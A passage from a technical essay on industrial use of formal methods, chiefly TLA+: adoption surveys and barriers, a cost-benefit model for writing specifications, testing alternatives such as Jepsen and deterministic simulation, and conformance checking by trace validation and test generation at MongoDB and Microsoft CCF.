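| Brugger and colleagues | 30, of whom they analysed 29 | 21 from universities or the public sector and 9 from industry; 17 help develop the tools they use | Professional contacts and referrals |

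Gleirscher and Marmsoler published a larger survey in 2020, in which 216 participants rated formal methods as useful but hard to use. Kaleeswaran and colleagues summarise the result by saying that participants were willing to use them where there was enough training and tool support.

These samples represent distributed-systems engineers poorly. Ten of the 16 industrial TLA+ reports in the review by Bögli and colleagues come from cloud computing, but none of the surveys focuses on people who build cloud services. Aerospace engineers also face obstacles that cloud teams do not. Some of Davis's interviewees complained that certification authorities give no credit for formal analysis, but a team that runs a database doesn't need approval from those authorities. The interviews by Brugger and colleagues are about proofs of code, which usually take far more work than checking a small model with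 TLC.

A more serious limitation is that almost everyone in these samples already knew something about formal methods. Davis chose organisations and individuals partly for their interest in the subject, and 11 of the 31 worked at Rockwell Collins, Davis's own employer. Eighteen said that use in their organisation had grown over the previous five years, but this is weak evidence about other companies. The reported growth also includes automatic code analysis, which Davis counted as a formal method.

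The evidence about people who had never considered formal methods comes mainly from recollections at AWS. Chris Newcombe, who introduced TLA+ there, had at first ignored the field because of its reputation for handling only tiny problems with great effort. According to *How Amazon Web Services Uses Formal Methods*, he changed his mind when he read that the researcher Pamela Zave had used Alloy to find serious bugs in Chord, a respected protocol from MIT. He then tried to persuade his colleagues, but most had no time. Brooker (2022) remembers that some of them did not believe anyone could overcome such bugs, while others had not yet suffered enough from them to think they needed help. These are the memories of enthusiasts at one company, but none of the reasons they report involves difficult mathematics.

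### Education, tools and organisation

Lack of education was the top barrier in both surveys that ranked barriers. Davis asked an open question about what keeps industry from adopting formal methods and received 120 responses. Twenty people made 27 comments about education. Some wanted training for engineers, while others wanted managers to learn what formal analysis is or certification staff to learn how to judge its results.

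Garavel and colleagues instead offered a list of 17 possible barriers, from which each expert could choose up to twelve:

| Barrier | Share of experts who chose it |
|---|---|
| Engineers lack proper training | 71.5% |
| Academic tools have limitations and lack professional maintenance | 66.9% |
| Poor integration into the industrial design process | 66.9% |
| Steep learning curve | 63.8% |
| Developers are reluctant to change how they work | 62.3% |
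| Managers are unaware of formal methods | 57.7% |
| Too costly, with no immediate benefit that companies can see | 26.9% |
| Other approaches to software quality work better | 13.1% |

Half of the experts also thought that universities pay too little attention to formal methods. One complained that existing courses frighten students off for life. But many of these experts have spent their careers developing formal methods, so they may find it easier to blame a lack of training than a weakness in the methods. Chiari and colleagues interviewed seven people who use a formal tool at work but do not research the subject. Five of them said that one can assess the quality of a complex system without formal methods, compared with 42% of the experts. The difference is in the direction one would expect, but seven people are too few to establish it.

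Complaints about tools are more specific. Five of Davis's interviewees said the tools were not user-friendly, and three of them named no other barrier. Of the 29 people whose interviews Brugger and colleagues analysed, 13 considered their tools immature and 16 mentioned slow performance, including one who gets annoyed when a proof takes more than ten seconds. Experts disagree about who should improve the tools. In the 2020 survey, 36% said universities should build only prototypes, 39% said they should invest in usable tools, and the rest rejected the choice.

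Automation also causes problems. Tools such as Dafny and Verus pass each claim to a solver, a program that searches for a proof by itself. This saves a lot of work, but when the solver fails, the engineer may be unable to tell whether the code is wrong, the tool has a bug, or the solver has failed to find a proof that exists. Too much information can overwhelm a solver, so people hide facts from it and split the proof into smaller pieces by hand. Nine of the 29 described their tools as black boxes, and ten said that counterexamples would help or already did. TLC users have an advantage here because a failed check comes with a concrete run that shows the failure.

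Even a concrete run can be hard to read. Kaleeswaran and colleagues asked 13 Bosch engineers to analyse the raw output of a model checker for an airbag system. They then watched a video about a tool that explains counterexamples, and used its explanations to analyse a power-steering system. Most found the explanations quicker and easier to understand. The experiment had no control group, and everyone saw the raw output first, so practice or an easier second example may account for some of the improvement.

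Proofs also have to be maintained as the code changes, a problem that 12 of the 29 interviewees raised. Eight complained of unstable proofs, where a small change to one definition breaks proofs elsewhere. Brugger and colleagues say that no mature solution exists. Some interviewees therefore prefer to verify code that rarely changes, which rules out much of a typical online service. A TLA+ specification does not break when someone edits the code, but it can go out of date without anyone noticing.

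The evidence on organisational barriers is less clear. The abstract of Davis's study, *Survey on the Barriers to the Industrial Adoption of Formal Methods*, puts the "industrial environment", which covers changes of staff, contracts and schedules, third after education and tools. Three responses were that formal analysis takes too long to fit into a project. Yet none of these complaints came from the eight users and managers of users, who had the most direct experience of real projects. All seven Dezyne users thought that formal methods shorten the time to market. But the vendor's management had proposed them as interviewees, and one of the study's authors works for the vendor, so dissatisfied customers may be missing.

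Communication is a problem even within teams that use proofs. Fifteen of the 29 people in the study by Brugger and colleagues found it hard to discuss their work with coworkers who are not verification experts. One reported that engineering teams refused to accept automatically generated code because it looked horrible.

### Are formal methods too hard to learn?

The most common explanation for slow adoption is that formal methods are too hard to learn. Almost two thirds of the experts in the 2020 survey chose the steep learning curve as a barrier. In the interviews about proofs, 19 of 29 people said the work requires a lot of expertise.

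AWS's experience seems to contradict this. Newcombe and colleagues report that engineers at every level learned TLA+ from scratch and got useful results within two to three weeks, some of them in the evenings and at weekends without any training. Part of the difference is that writing a specification and running TLC requires less skill than constructing a proof. The AWS engineers were also working on systems they knew well.

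The AWS figure also leaves out people who gave up or never started. In 2025, Brooker and Desai reported that many engineers at AWS had struggled with TLA+. The earlier account is good evidence that a motivated engineer can learn TLA+ without a degree in logic, but it can't show how long an average engineer would need.

Two to three weeks is also a long time for someone with a deadline. Newcombe and colleagues write that engineers have almost no spare time for such things "unless compelled by need". DynamoDB's creator had that need, because a mistake in his design could have destroyed customers' data. An engineer without such a problem would find it hard to justify the same two weeks to a manager. Some of the people who name the learning curve as a barrier may therefore mean that learning isn't worth the time, rather than that it is too difficult.

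### Learning the notation and learning to abstract

Engineers learning TLA+ have to learn to read and write its notation, such as the prime marks and `/\`, and to abstract, which means deciding what to put into the model and what to leave out. In the election among three machines, for example, the author has to decide whether a machine can crash and forget its vote. TLC can't find the double vote caused by such crashes if the model leaves them out, but a model that includes every disk write and timer may be too large for TLC to check.

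Bögli and colleagues found both difficulties in the industrial reports. PlusCal makes the notation easier because it resembles ordinary code, but its users still have to choose the right level of detail.

In the Bosch survey of 41 engineers, 44% found formal notation at least slightly hard to understand, 34% found it at least slightly easy, and the rest were neutral. Even among the 11 self-described experts, five found it at least slightly hard and three found it at least slightly easy. When Kaleeswaran and colleagues asked how hard it was to identify specifications that contradict each other, 73% answered "hard". That task requires an engineer to understand what the specifications mean together, as well as what each symbol stands for. One expert said that the notation was straightforward and that using it to express real requirements was harder. These are the engineers' own ratings, and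 they concern notations other than TLA+. Spotting a contradiction is also a different task from building a model.

Interviewees told Chiari and colleagues that Dezyne was difficult, especially for complex algorithms, even though its language looks much like ordinary programming. The researchers suggest that this similarity should make it fairly easy for experienced programmers to learn. One interviewee described the main problem as "Am I modelling the right thing?" Six of the 29 people who work on proofs said it was hard to find the right level of abstraction. Another said the bottleneck was getting what the user wants out of someone's head and into writing.

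A more familiar notation may still persuade more people to try formal methods. Newcombe and colleagues left all TLA+ code out of their article because it looks unfamiliar and can put off newcomers, and many AWS teams later chose P, which looks more familiar. But engineers have to work out which details of a system matter, whatever the notation. One expert in the 2020 survey wanted non-specialists to learn "mathematical thinking and the capacity of abstraction, not formal methods per se".

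Neither the surveys nor the AWS reports measure how well people learn to abstract. AWS's figure of two to three weeks covers learning both to abstract and to write TLA+, and the Bosch engineers rated difficulty without building a model in the study. A classroom experiment could separate the two skills by giving one group of students a finished model to translate into TLA+ and another group only a description of the system.

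## Is it reasonable for a team to do without formal methods?

For many teams, formal methods may not be worth their cost. Mike Dodds has spent years discussing possible projects with clients of Galois, a formal methods company, and most of those talks ended without a project that would help the client. In Galois' *What Works (and Doesn't) Selling Formal Methods*, he considers engineers mostly rational about costs and benefits, and rejects the theory that they hold back because they are uninformed or conservative.

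The argument that low use is rational has four premises:

- Most bugs are cheap to fix after release.
- Few components have the kind of concurrency in which a specification exposes errors.
- When a specification prevents a failure, nobody sees the failure, so the benefit is invisible.
- Cheaper methods catch many of the same errors.

All four arguments are more convincing for proofs of code than for checking a design with TLC. Wayne, in *Why Don't People Use Formal Methods?*, cites IronFleet, a Microsoft project that took 3.7 person-years to produce 5,000 lines of proved code, or about four lines a day. That figure dates from before AI models could write such proofs. Wayne thinks proving code in full is a waste of money for most of the industry. Dodds's main example is also a proof, of Amazon's cryptography library. Clients of a proof project pay for months of definitions and intermediate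 steps and get most of the benefit only at the end, whereas a few tests can find a few bugs on the first day.

Checking a design usually takes weeks. Wayne, who teaches TLA+ for a living, thinks the obstacle to checking designs is social: "people just don't see the point".

### What a bug costs

In *Formal Methods can't fix everything and that's okay* (2023), an issue of his newsletter Computer Things, Wayne writes that bugs in most software do little damage, and that some combination of tests, type systems and code review is enough for such software. He also argues that 99% correct software costs far less than 100% correct software, and that a team may do better to spend the difference on usability.

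Dodds was surprised to find the same attitude among makers of systems that fly or drive. One manufacturer believed its product was already more reliable than its competitors', and it neither won nor lost sales on reliability. It did want relief from compliance testing, which required its engineers to write huge numbers of tests by hand before it could sell anything.

*Role, cost, and complexity of software in the real-world* (Bernardi, Francalanza et al., 2025) argues that the costs of major software failures over 40 years justify formal verification. Those failures prove that some bugs are ruinous, but a team also needs to know how likely its own bugs are to be ruinous.

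A specification pays for itself if p × q × L is greater than C. Here C is the cost of the specification, and p is the probability that the design contains a serious error that the specification would expose and the team's other checks would miss. The probability that such an error ever does harm is q, and the loss if it does is L. The numbers below are invented for illustration, based on an assumed cost of $5,000 a week for an engineer.

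| | Replicated storage | Internal job queue | Web form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible error | Loses customers' data | Sometimes runs a job twice | Shows a wrong total |
| Cost of specification (C) | $20,000 | $10,000 | $5,000 |
| Chance of an error that only the specification finds (p) | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Chance that it does harm (q) | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| Loss if it does (L) | $2,000,000 | $50,000 | $2,000 |
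| Expected loss avoided | $100,000 | $2,500 | $200 |

Specifying the storage system returns five times its cost. Specifying the web form would lose money even if the form were certain to contain an error, because repairing the error costs only $2,000. Once an engineer corrects the form's code, it shows the right total, but correcting a storage bug doesn't bring back lost data. According to *How Amazon Web Services Uses Formal Methods*, AWS already had mechanisms to detect bugs in production and limit their impact, but these could not undo permanent damage to customers' data, so Chris Newcombe began looking for a way to prevent such bugs.

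The least certain number is p, for which no company has published data. If good testing had already reduced p for the storage system from 10% to 2%, the expected gain would fall to $20,000 and the specification would only break even. For a team new to TLA+, two or three weeks of learning would also add $10,000 to $15,000 to the cost of its first specification.

### Which components are worth specifying

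Wayne, in *The Business Case for Formal Methods*, advises against specifying anything that would take less than a week to build. He also expects little benefit when an engineer can keep the system in their head, or when the likely bugs are simple, such as an uncaught exception.

Brooker (2024) argues in *Formal Methods* that a formal design is more valuable the closer the requirements are to the laws of physics rather than to users' opinions. The requirements for user interfaces, web sites and pricing logic may change so often that a careful design has little value by the time the product is finished. By contrast, the main requirement for a database that must never lose a confirmed write stays the same for years.

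These rules exclude most software, but errors of timing also occur outside databases. Wayne gives the example of a platform for trading carbon credits, where the owner of a credit may offer it to several companies at once:

- Acme offers its credit to Nologo and then also to Brandco.
- Brandco accepts and becomes the owner.
- Nologo accepts Acme's old offer, and the platform takes the credit away from Brandco, which never offered it to anyone.

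Wayne wrote a fifty-line specification of this platform in five minutes, and the model checker found the error in two seconds. A beginner would need far longer to write one. The same error can occur wherever people can act on an outdated offer, booking or approval. Many ordinary business systems therefore contain a component worth specifying, and the team can leave the other components unspecified.

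### Invisible benefits

Clients who pay for a proof often can't tell what they have bought. The proof of Amazon's cryptography library came with a page of 30 or 40 caveats about what it covers. Dodds has seen such caveats disappear as a client's engineers explain the result to managers, and managers to the publicity department, which announces that the system has no bugs. Everyone is angry when someone finds one a few months later. Ray Richards, writing about the defence industry, says a company can't make a business decision to adopt a design technology unless it can clearly measure the benefit.

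The problem is smaller with TLC, which produces a concrete counterexample. Usually nobody learns whether the failure it shows would have happened in practice, but in one of Wayne's cases it did. David Turner found a significant fault within three days of modelling existing parts of the search engine Elasticsearch. Three months after he fixed it, a user reported the same fault in an older version.

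Wayne also describes a project at the education company eSpark Learning, where two days of writing specifications exposed several major bugs. He estimates that this saved 200,000 in revenue and 100,000 in maintenance a year. Wayne led the project himself, and his revenue estimate is based on the assumption that the bugs would have driven away an important customer.

A manager who has to justify every week of work may refuse to fund a specification that would save the company money, because the savings are invisible. This helps to explain the low use of formal methods, but it does not show that low use is best for the company.

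### Cheaper ways to test the real program

Dodds finds it hard to recommend a formal methods project to a client who has hardly any tests. Brooker and Desai cite a 2014 study by Yuan and colleagues, who found that 92% of catastrophic failures in the distributed systems they examined began with incorrect handling of a nonfatal error. Error-handling code rarely runs, and teams test it less than other code. Wayne believes that slightly more thorough testing could have prevented the vast majority of outages in distributed systems.

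Three methods go well beyond ordinary tests. They all run the real program, so they can find coding errors that a model of the design leaves out.

**Property-based testing** generates random inputs and checks that a stated property holds for each. *Using Lightweight Formal Methods to Validate a Key-Value Storage Node* (Bornholt, Joshi and colleagues, 2021) describes how AWS used it on ShardStore, which stores S3's data on individual machines. For each component, the engineers wrote a much simpler program that should give the same answers. For example, a lookup table stood in for a complicated index on disk. The test applies the same random sequence of reads, writes, restarts and crashes to both versions and compares the results. When the results differ, the tool automatically shortens the sequence, in one case from 61 operations to six.

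The engineers ran tens of millions of test sequences before each release. Together with a tool that explores the possible orders of concurrent steps in the code, these tests stopped 16 problems from reaching production. One was a simple error in handling pieces of data close to the size of a disk page, which a TLA+ model would almost certainly have left out. Another occurred only if a random identifier matched a marker in the data and a crash lost one of two neighbouring pages.

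Random tests can still miss whole regions of a program. At ShardStore, every test used such a large cache that the code for handling a missing entry hardly ever ran, and a human reviewer found a bug in that code. Setting up the method took two experts nine months of full-time work and a third expert three months, although ShardStore's own engineers have since taken over most of the work. The tests cover a single machine, and AWS uses P and TLA+ for protocols between machines.

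Deterministic simulation testing runs a whole distributed system inside one process, where the simulator controls the clock, the network, the disks and every random choice, so engineers can replay any failure exactly. The databases FoundationDB and TigerBeetle are known for it. In *Protocol-Aware Deterministic Simulation Testing* (2026), TigerBeetle explains that its simulator can run months of operation in minutes and inspect each machine from the inside. A test that checks only the answers would miss a permanently stuck machine if a majority of the others could still answer every request. The simulator also checks that all machines store identical bytes on disk.

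TigerBeetle's engineers designed the database to be deterministic. A team whose program depends on ordinary threads and clocks would first have to put them under the simulator's control.

**Fault injection** runs the finished program on real machines and disrupts them. The best-known example is Kyle Kingsbury's testing project, Jepsen, which kills processes, cuts network connections, shifts clocks and damages files while clients send requests, then checks whether the answers are consistent with the database's guarantees. Jepsen has tested more than two dozen systems since 2013 and found lost data, outdated reads and conflicting locks. Jepsen's *YugaByte DB 1.1.9* reports a memory leak and a race condition in leader election that could take down the whole cluster indefinitely. TLC could find an election race if the model included the relevant steps, but not a memory leak, which is a fault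 in the code.

TigerBeetle paid Jepsen to test its database, and Jepsen found errors that TigerBeetle's own tests had missed. *TigerBeetle 0.16.11* (Kingsbury, 2025) reports seven crashes and two safety errors. In the more serious safety error, searches with more than one condition left out some of the results. Four of TigerBeetle's own random testing programs, including the simulator, ran searches but had missed this error. *Fuzzer Blind Spots (Meet Jepsen!)* (TigerBeetle, 2025) explains that two of the programs never combined conditions. The other two generated records in which matching ones always sat next to each other in every index, so the faulty code for skipping ahead never ran. Three of the crashes involved upgrades between versions, which the company had not tested in this way.

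### What testing misses

Kingsbury warns that his method can prove the presence of bugs but not their absence. The same is true of the other two methods, because all three sample from an enormous number of possible runs. Hoverbear's *Common Safety Pitfalls Found by Jepsen* mentions research by Majumdar and Niksic showing that a small random sample of failure scenarios can be enough to reach a specific coverage goal. Such a sample helps find errors that many scenarios can trigger, but it helps much less with errors that need one long, exact sequence.

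If an error occurs in one of every billion random test runs, ten million runs have about a 1% chance of finding it. A service with S3's 2013 traffic would handle a billion requests in 15 minutes. This comparison understates how well testing works, because testers cause crashes and network failures far more often than they occur naturally. But such tests missed a DynamoDB bug that took 35 steps to trigger, and TLC, the TLA+ model checker, later found it.

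Testing also needs a program to test. By the time a test exposes a flaw in the design, the team has already built it.

There is also reason to doubt that engineers avoid formal methods because they have chosen an alternative that takes less work. Dodds sees many projects with few tests or no code review. Brooker and Desai report that many experienced engineers who join AWS don't know deterministic simulation, and that property-based testing and fault injection are similarly underused. A team can't justify skipping formal methods by pointing to alternatives it doesn't use.

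### Does early checking speed up delivery?

Brooker goes further, saying that engineers who build large distributed systems without formal methods are probably wasting time and money. His first reason is that programmers can start building before they have finished the design, so changing the design then means changing code. His second is that changing a system becomes many times more expensive once it has customers, because some of them will depend on every detail of its behaviour.

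The calculation above ignores this saving. Suppose there is also a 20% chance of a design error that testing would find only after the team has written the code, and that the repair would then take six weeks and cost $30,000. A specification would save a further $6,000 on average. For the job queue, the expected benefit rises from $2,500 to $8,500, close to the specification's cost of $10,000. For the well-tested storage system, where the specification only broke even before, it would now save more than it costs.

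The evidence for faster delivery consists mostly of estimates by people who favour formal methods. Wayne reports that one AWS engineer thought modelling had cut two months from a four-month schedule. Engineers at Rackspace, a hosting company, analysed a production system in Alloy and found a fault so severe that they had to redo a year of work. At Cockroach Labs, which makes a distributed database, engineers used a model to find a bug that would otherwise have taken more than ten hours to debug. Ten hours are worth only $1,250 at the rate used above, though Wayne considers it more important that the engineers could trust their fix.

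Hall (2007), in *Realising the Benefits of Formal Methods*, says that projects using a process built around formal specification cost no more than conventional ones. One such project had 0.04 defects per thousand lines of code, compared with an average of 1.05 for organisations with the highest rating for their development process. This compares one project with an average over different kinds of software, so the formal methods may not explain the whole difference. Hall also presents a curve in which an error costs more the later a team finds it, but gives no source for it. None of these accounts compares similar teams with and without a specification.

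### Overload, delay and cost

AWS's engineers also said that specification is not good for predicting slowdowns that clients make worse by resending requests. A liveness check would pass, because a slow server does eventually answer. TLA+ can express a time limit on every response, but AWS's disks, networks and operating systems don't guarantee one, and AWS doesn't count a very short delay as an error. Some systems that collapse in this way recover only after the load has fallen far below its normal level.

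*Formal Methods Only Solve Half My Problems* (Brooker, 2022) lists other questions that safety and liveness don't cover: how long customers will wait, what the service will cost to run, what hardware it will run on, and how durability changes with the number of copies. Brooker uses prototypes, formulas and simulations to answer them. He finds simulations among the most useful, although they take a lot of work and their results depend on the assumptions. Brooker and Desai report that adding probabilities to a model checker such as TLC can make it possible to estimate delay from an existing specification.

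Kingsbury found a problem of this kind in TigerBeetle. The machines passed each new entry around a ring, so one dead machine could cut off those behind it. When he stopped one of three machines, request times rose from at most 50 milliseconds to about a hundred seconds, and stayed there until he restarted the machine almost 1,000 seconds later. The requests still completed, so checking the liveness property that every request eventually gets an answer would not have exposed the fault. TigerBeetle has since redesigned the ring and added performance tests to its simulator.

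### Which teams can do without

A team that builds web pages or internal reports on top of an existing database can reasonably do without formal methods. Most of its bugs do little damage and can be reversed, and the database already keeps copies of the data consistent. Improving its tests is usually the best use of a spare month.

The answer is less clear for bookings, payments and other processes in which several people act on information that may be out of date. Errors here can be expensive, but a few weeks of learning may cost more than the first specification saves. If someone on the team already knows TLA+ or Alloy, spending a day or two specifying the riskiest process is easy to justify.

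Skipping a specification is hard to defend when a team designs its own way of replicating data, granting locks or committing transactions, and a mistake could destroy customers' data. Using a published algorithm removes only part of the risk because engineers usually have to modify it to fit a real system, as AWS found.

TigerBeetle is the best evidence that a team can do without formal methods. It is a financial database built on an established replication protocol, and Kingsbury attributes its robustness largely to its simulations and other tests. After its engineers fixed the search error, he found no further violation of its main guarantee, that transactions take effect one at a time in an order that matches real time. Other teams could do the same only if they are willing to design the whole program around testing, as TigerBeetle's engineers did.

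## How can a team tell whether its code follows the specification?

TLC checks a model rather than the code customers depend on, so a passed check protects them only if the code behaves as the specification allows. Conformance checking is any method of testing whether it does.

### What it means to follow a specification

Code and specification describe a system in different terms. The election specification has two variables, `vote` and `leaders`, while a real program for the same election has buffers, timers and files, and perhaps no variable called `vote`. To compare the two, someone has to write a mapping, a rule that computes the specification's variables from the program's state. For example, the mapping might read `vote[c]` from the file where machine c saves its vote, and count c as a leader if a flag in its memory is set.

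The mapping turns every run of the program into a sequence of model states. Most program steps, such as copying a buffer, change neither `vote` nor `leaders`, so the model state simply repeats. TLA+ allows such repetitions, called stuttering steps, in every behaviour. The code refines the specification if each of its runs, viewed through the mapping, is one of the specification's behaviours:

```
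B_code ⊆ B_spec
```

Refinement lets a team apply results about the specification to the program. If `OneLeader` holds in every behaviour of the specification and the code refines it, then no run of the program has two leaders. The program doesn't need to produce every behaviour the specification allows. For instance, it may always let machine a stand first. If the specification has no fairness condition, the program may even do nothing.

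*Validating Traces of Distributed Programs Against TLA+ Specifications* (Cirstea, Kuppe and colleagues, 2024) calls proving refinement from a high-level design to real code "a daunting task". One difficulty is that ordinary programming languages don't let programmers control which operations happen as a single indivisible step. Most teams therefore test for refinement instead of proving it.

### Faulty code and outdated specifications

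A correct design does not guarantee correct code. The Raft protocol has a TLA+ specification and a detailed guide for programmers, yet Lim reports in *Finding bugs in Raft implementations* that the testing company Antithesis found bugs in every implementation it tested. The programmers of Microsoft's Confidential Consortium Framework (CCF) left out a condition on when a leader may treat an entry from an earlier leader as committed, even though the Raft paper explains it at length.

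Other faults come from shortcuts in the code. In two-phase commit, a manager asks several databases whether they are prepared to carry out a transaction, and tells them to commit once all have agreed. In the specification, the manager keeps the set of databases that have agreed. A programmer might use a counter instead, which works until one database times out and sends its answer again. The manager then counts that database twice and may tell the databases to commit before all of them have agreed.

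A specification that matches the code when it is finished can also stop matching soon afterwards. *Yet more code conformance checking*, a mailing-list post by an engineer on the Internet Computer, a blockchain platform, describes one case. The engineer had used TLA+ to find a concurrency bug in the platform's Bitcoin token that could have been worth millions to an attacker. The team fixed the bug, the new model passed, and the engineer went through the model with the lead developer. A couple of weeks later, someone adding a feature accidentally reintroduced a variation of the bug. Nobody was comparing the model with the code any more, and only a manual security review caught the mistake in time.

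### Trace validation

Trace validation compares recorded runs of the program with the specification. It has four steps:

1. Programmers add log statements where the program completes a step that matches an action in the specification, for example when it sends a message, takes a lock or writes to disk. An entry typically contains the time, the name of the action and the changes to the model's variables.
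2. They run the program's tests, preferably with crashes and delays, and collect the logs.
3. A script merges the logs of all machines into one sequence. Clocks on different machines disagree slightly, and if the merged log put a victory before the vote that decided it, correct code would look faulty. Teams avoid this by running all the machines under one clock, or by attaching counters to messages so that receiving a message always gets a higher number than sending it.
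4. TLC searches for a behaviour of the specification that matches the log line by line. The engineers write a second specification for this purpose, which reuses the original actions but allows each one only when the next line of the log agrees with it.

The log can leave out variables that are too large to record or that the program encrypts. TLC then tries every value that the specification permits. Suppose the election program logs each action and the machine that took it, along with changes to `leaders`, but never logs `vote`:

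| Log line | Votes of a, b and c that fit the log so far |
|---|---|
| a stands | a, none, none |
| b stands | a, b, none |
| c votes | either a, b, a or a, b, b |
| a wins | a, b, a |

After the third line, c could have voted for either candidate, a or b. If c voted for b, then a has only one of the three votes, and the specification does not let it win. TLC rules out that possibility at the fourth line. The possibility that c voted for a remains, so TLC accepts the log.

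If c crashes, loses the record of its vote and votes again, the fifth line of the log is "c votes". TLC rejects the log at that line because `Vote` is only possible for a machine that hasn't voted. TLC finds this error before a second leader appears, even though the log doesn't show whom each machine voted for.

Cirstea and colleagues define the test with two sets. S contains the behaviours that the specification allows, and T contains all state sequences that fit the log, whatever values the missing variables take. TLC accepts the log if S and T share at least one sequence. Requiring all of T to lie within S would be too strict, because T also includes sequences based on the wrong guess that c voted for b.

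### What an accepted log proves

An accepted log proves that the specification allows some behaviour that fits the log, but the program may have done something else. Suppose node c voted for b, and a counting error made node a declare itself leader with only its own vote. The log would contain the same four lines as before, and TLC would accept it because the specification allows a behaviour in which c voted for a. Logging the votes would expose the error. A log that recorded only the number of steps would let almost any run pass.

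Missing information also makes the search larger. Cirstea and colleagues counted the states that TLC examined to accept a 73-line log of two-phase commit with twelve databases:

| Content of the log | States, breadth-first search | States, depth-first search |
|---|---|---|
| All variables, actions and their arguments | 74 | 74 |
| Actions and their arguments | about 11,000 | 86 |
| Variables only | not finished after an hour | 209 |
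| Names of actions only | about 2.5 million | about 27,000 |

TLC usually uses breadth-first search, which follows all guesses in parallel. Depth-first search follows one guess as far as it can and stops at the first complete match, which is enough here. Logs with little detail can still help find errors early on. With 16 databases and only the names of actions in the log, TLC exposed the counter bug in less than a minute.

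Even a complete log covers only one run. Kuppe's *Trace Validation* notes that the method checks only some of the possible executions, so its value depends on how varied the tests are. The method also can't test liveness properties, because every log is finite.

A log may be rejected because of a mistake in the code, the log statements, the mapping or the specification, and the rejection doesn't show which. *OmniLink* (2026), a recent tool for trace validation, doesn't assume that the code, the logging or the model is correct, and reports a failure whenever they are inconsistent. For a rejected log, TLC shows the longest stretch it could match, and the engineer investigates from there. It can't produce a counterexample, because no single behaviour explains why nothing matches.

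Cirstea and colleagues found mismatches in every system they tried, including two implementations of Raft. In the ring algorithm from the first section, which detects when all machines have finished, the mismatches had several causes. The specification treated passing a token between neighbours as one step, but the program sent and received it in two. The program also combined two steps that the specification kept separate. After adjusting the logging, the researchers found that the program let a machine send itself a message, which the specification ruled out for no important reason. Only the last mismatch, in which machines kept passing the token when they should have stopped, was an error in the code. Thousands of logs have since matched the specification.

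Kuppe's *Validating System Executions With The TLAPlus Tools* reports that the method exposed a rounding error in a Raft implementation that let a candidate win with too few votes. In a cluster of three servers, for example, a program that rounds half the votes down from 1.5 to 1 would let a candidate elect itself.

### Why trace validation failed at MongoDB

MongoDB's engineers tried trace validation on their database server in 2020. They wanted to collect logs from 423 handwritten tests and 23 randomised test suites and check them against all their specifications whenever someone changed the code. They began with a 345-line specification of how machines learn which log entries are committed. After ten weeks, they had checked five handwritten tests and one randomised test, and they gave up. *eXtreme Modelling in Practice* reports that one of the handwritten tests passed, but A. Jesse Jiryu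 Davis, one of the engineers, recalled in a 2025 retrospective, *Conformance Checking at MongoDB*, that the traces never matched.

The hardest part was recording a machine's state. Each log entry contained all four of the machine's variables, and the program had to write it after a change but before the change was visible to any other machine. MongoDB's server runs many threads, which protect their data with locks. The threads must take those locks in a fixed order to avoid blocking each other forever. Suppose reading the variables requires locks A, B and C, in that order. The code that makes a machine leader already holds A and C when it needs to write a log entry. Taking B would then break the order, but if the code releases C first, another thread may announce the new leader before the log entry exists. Finding a way around such problems took about a month.

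The specification was also too simple. It assumed there was never more than one leader and that all machines learned of a new election at the same moment. In the real system, two leaders can exist briefly, and news of an election spreads gradually. The engineers added or changed 252 lines of the specification, which raised the number of states from 42,034 to 371,368 and the model-checking time from two seconds to 14 minutes.

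They handled other differences with a script that edited the logs. For instance, when a machine became leader, the script recorded the old leader as stepping down at the same instant, even though it hadn't. The engineers worried that a mistake in the script might hide a real bug.

Trace validation detected one real fault, in which the server counted a newly added machine towards a majority before that machine had safely stored its copy of the data. The engineers already knew about this fault and had deliberately specified the correct behaviour. The mismatch appeared four steps into a run of almost 2,700 events, so TLC checked none of the later events, and the engineers had to change the test to avoid the fault.

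They stopped because they expected every further specification to take nearly as much work as the first. The next candidate described the server's locks and shared no variables with the first, so they could have reused little of the logging code or the script.

### Generating tests from the specification

Test generation works in the opposite direction, taking behaviours from the specification and forcing the program to follow them. This tests whether B_spec ⊆ B_code. It suits programs whose steps a test can control completely. MongoDB's engineers rejected it for the server because a new leader can emerge at any time, and forcing the server to follow a script would have changed it too much for the test to be realistic.

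They used it on another product, a since-discontinued database for mobile devices. Users could edit data offline, and when their devices reconnected, an algorithm merged the edits so that everyone had the same data. Suppose a list contains 1, 2 and 3. One user changes the third element to 4 while another deletes the second. Both must end up with 1 and 4, so the algorithm has to redirect the first edit to what is now the second position. The company was rewriting the server's version of this algorithm in a different programming language, and the old and new versions had to agree in every case.

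Max Hirschhorn spent two weeks translating the 21 most complex merging rules, about 1,000 lines of code, into TLA+. TLC crashed when one user swapped two elements and another moved one. The cause was an infinite loop in the original program, which heavy randomised testing had missed. The team dropped the swap operation.

Hirschhorn then had TLC output every behaviour for three users who each make one edit to a list of three elements, and a program turned each behaviour into a test, which gave 4,913 tests. That is 17 × 17 × 17, which fits each user having 17 possible edits: three elements to overwrite, four places to insert a new one, six moves, three deletions and clearing the whole list.

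| Tests of the merging rules | Branches covered, out of 86 |
|---|---|
| 36 handwritten tests | 18 (21%) |
| About 8 million randomised runs | 79 (92%) |
| 4,913 generated tests | 86 (100%) |

All the generated tests passed, and the whole project took one engineer four weeks. The tests covered every branch, meaning each path the code can take at a decision point. This is good evidence that the small lists exercised every rule, but a branch that gives the right answer for a list of three elements could still give a wrong one for a list of thirty.

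MongoDB has since used test generation on WiredTiger, the component that stores data on a single machine. This component is a separate module in the specification of MongoDB's distributed transactions, so engineers could generate tests from that module alone. MongoDB's *Towards Model-based Verification of a Key-Value Storage Engine* (2026) reports 87,143 tests, which cover all states of a model with two keys and two transactions and take about 40 minutes to generate and run. The company does not say whether the tests exposed any bugs.

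Researchers have also extended test generation to whole distributed systems. Davis describes Mocket, which modifies Java programs so that they follow a behaviour from the specification step by step, and SandTable, which does something similar by intercepting a program's calls to the operating system. Both tools have to control the order of events. Howard and colleagues point out that SandTable does this by intercepting network messages, which makes it unsuitable for CCF, where messages are encrypted.

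### What went differently at Microsoft

When the CCF team started trace validation in spring 2023, it had, like MongoDB, a large existing C++ program and a specification that didn't match it. CCF already had a test driver that ran the machines in a fixed order under one clock and could delay or lose messages. The engineers added 15 log statements to the program in about a day. These statements record messages, changes of role, and the length of a machine's transaction log rather than its contents. The engineers leave them out of the version that customers run.

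The engineers found four of the six serious bugs during this work. In one case, trace validation showed that when a machine rejected new entries, the code could lower the leader's record of that machine's progress, while the specification left it unchanged. The engineers changed one line of the specification to match the code. Simulation with TLC then found the 34-state counterexample described earlier, which showed that the code was unsafe.

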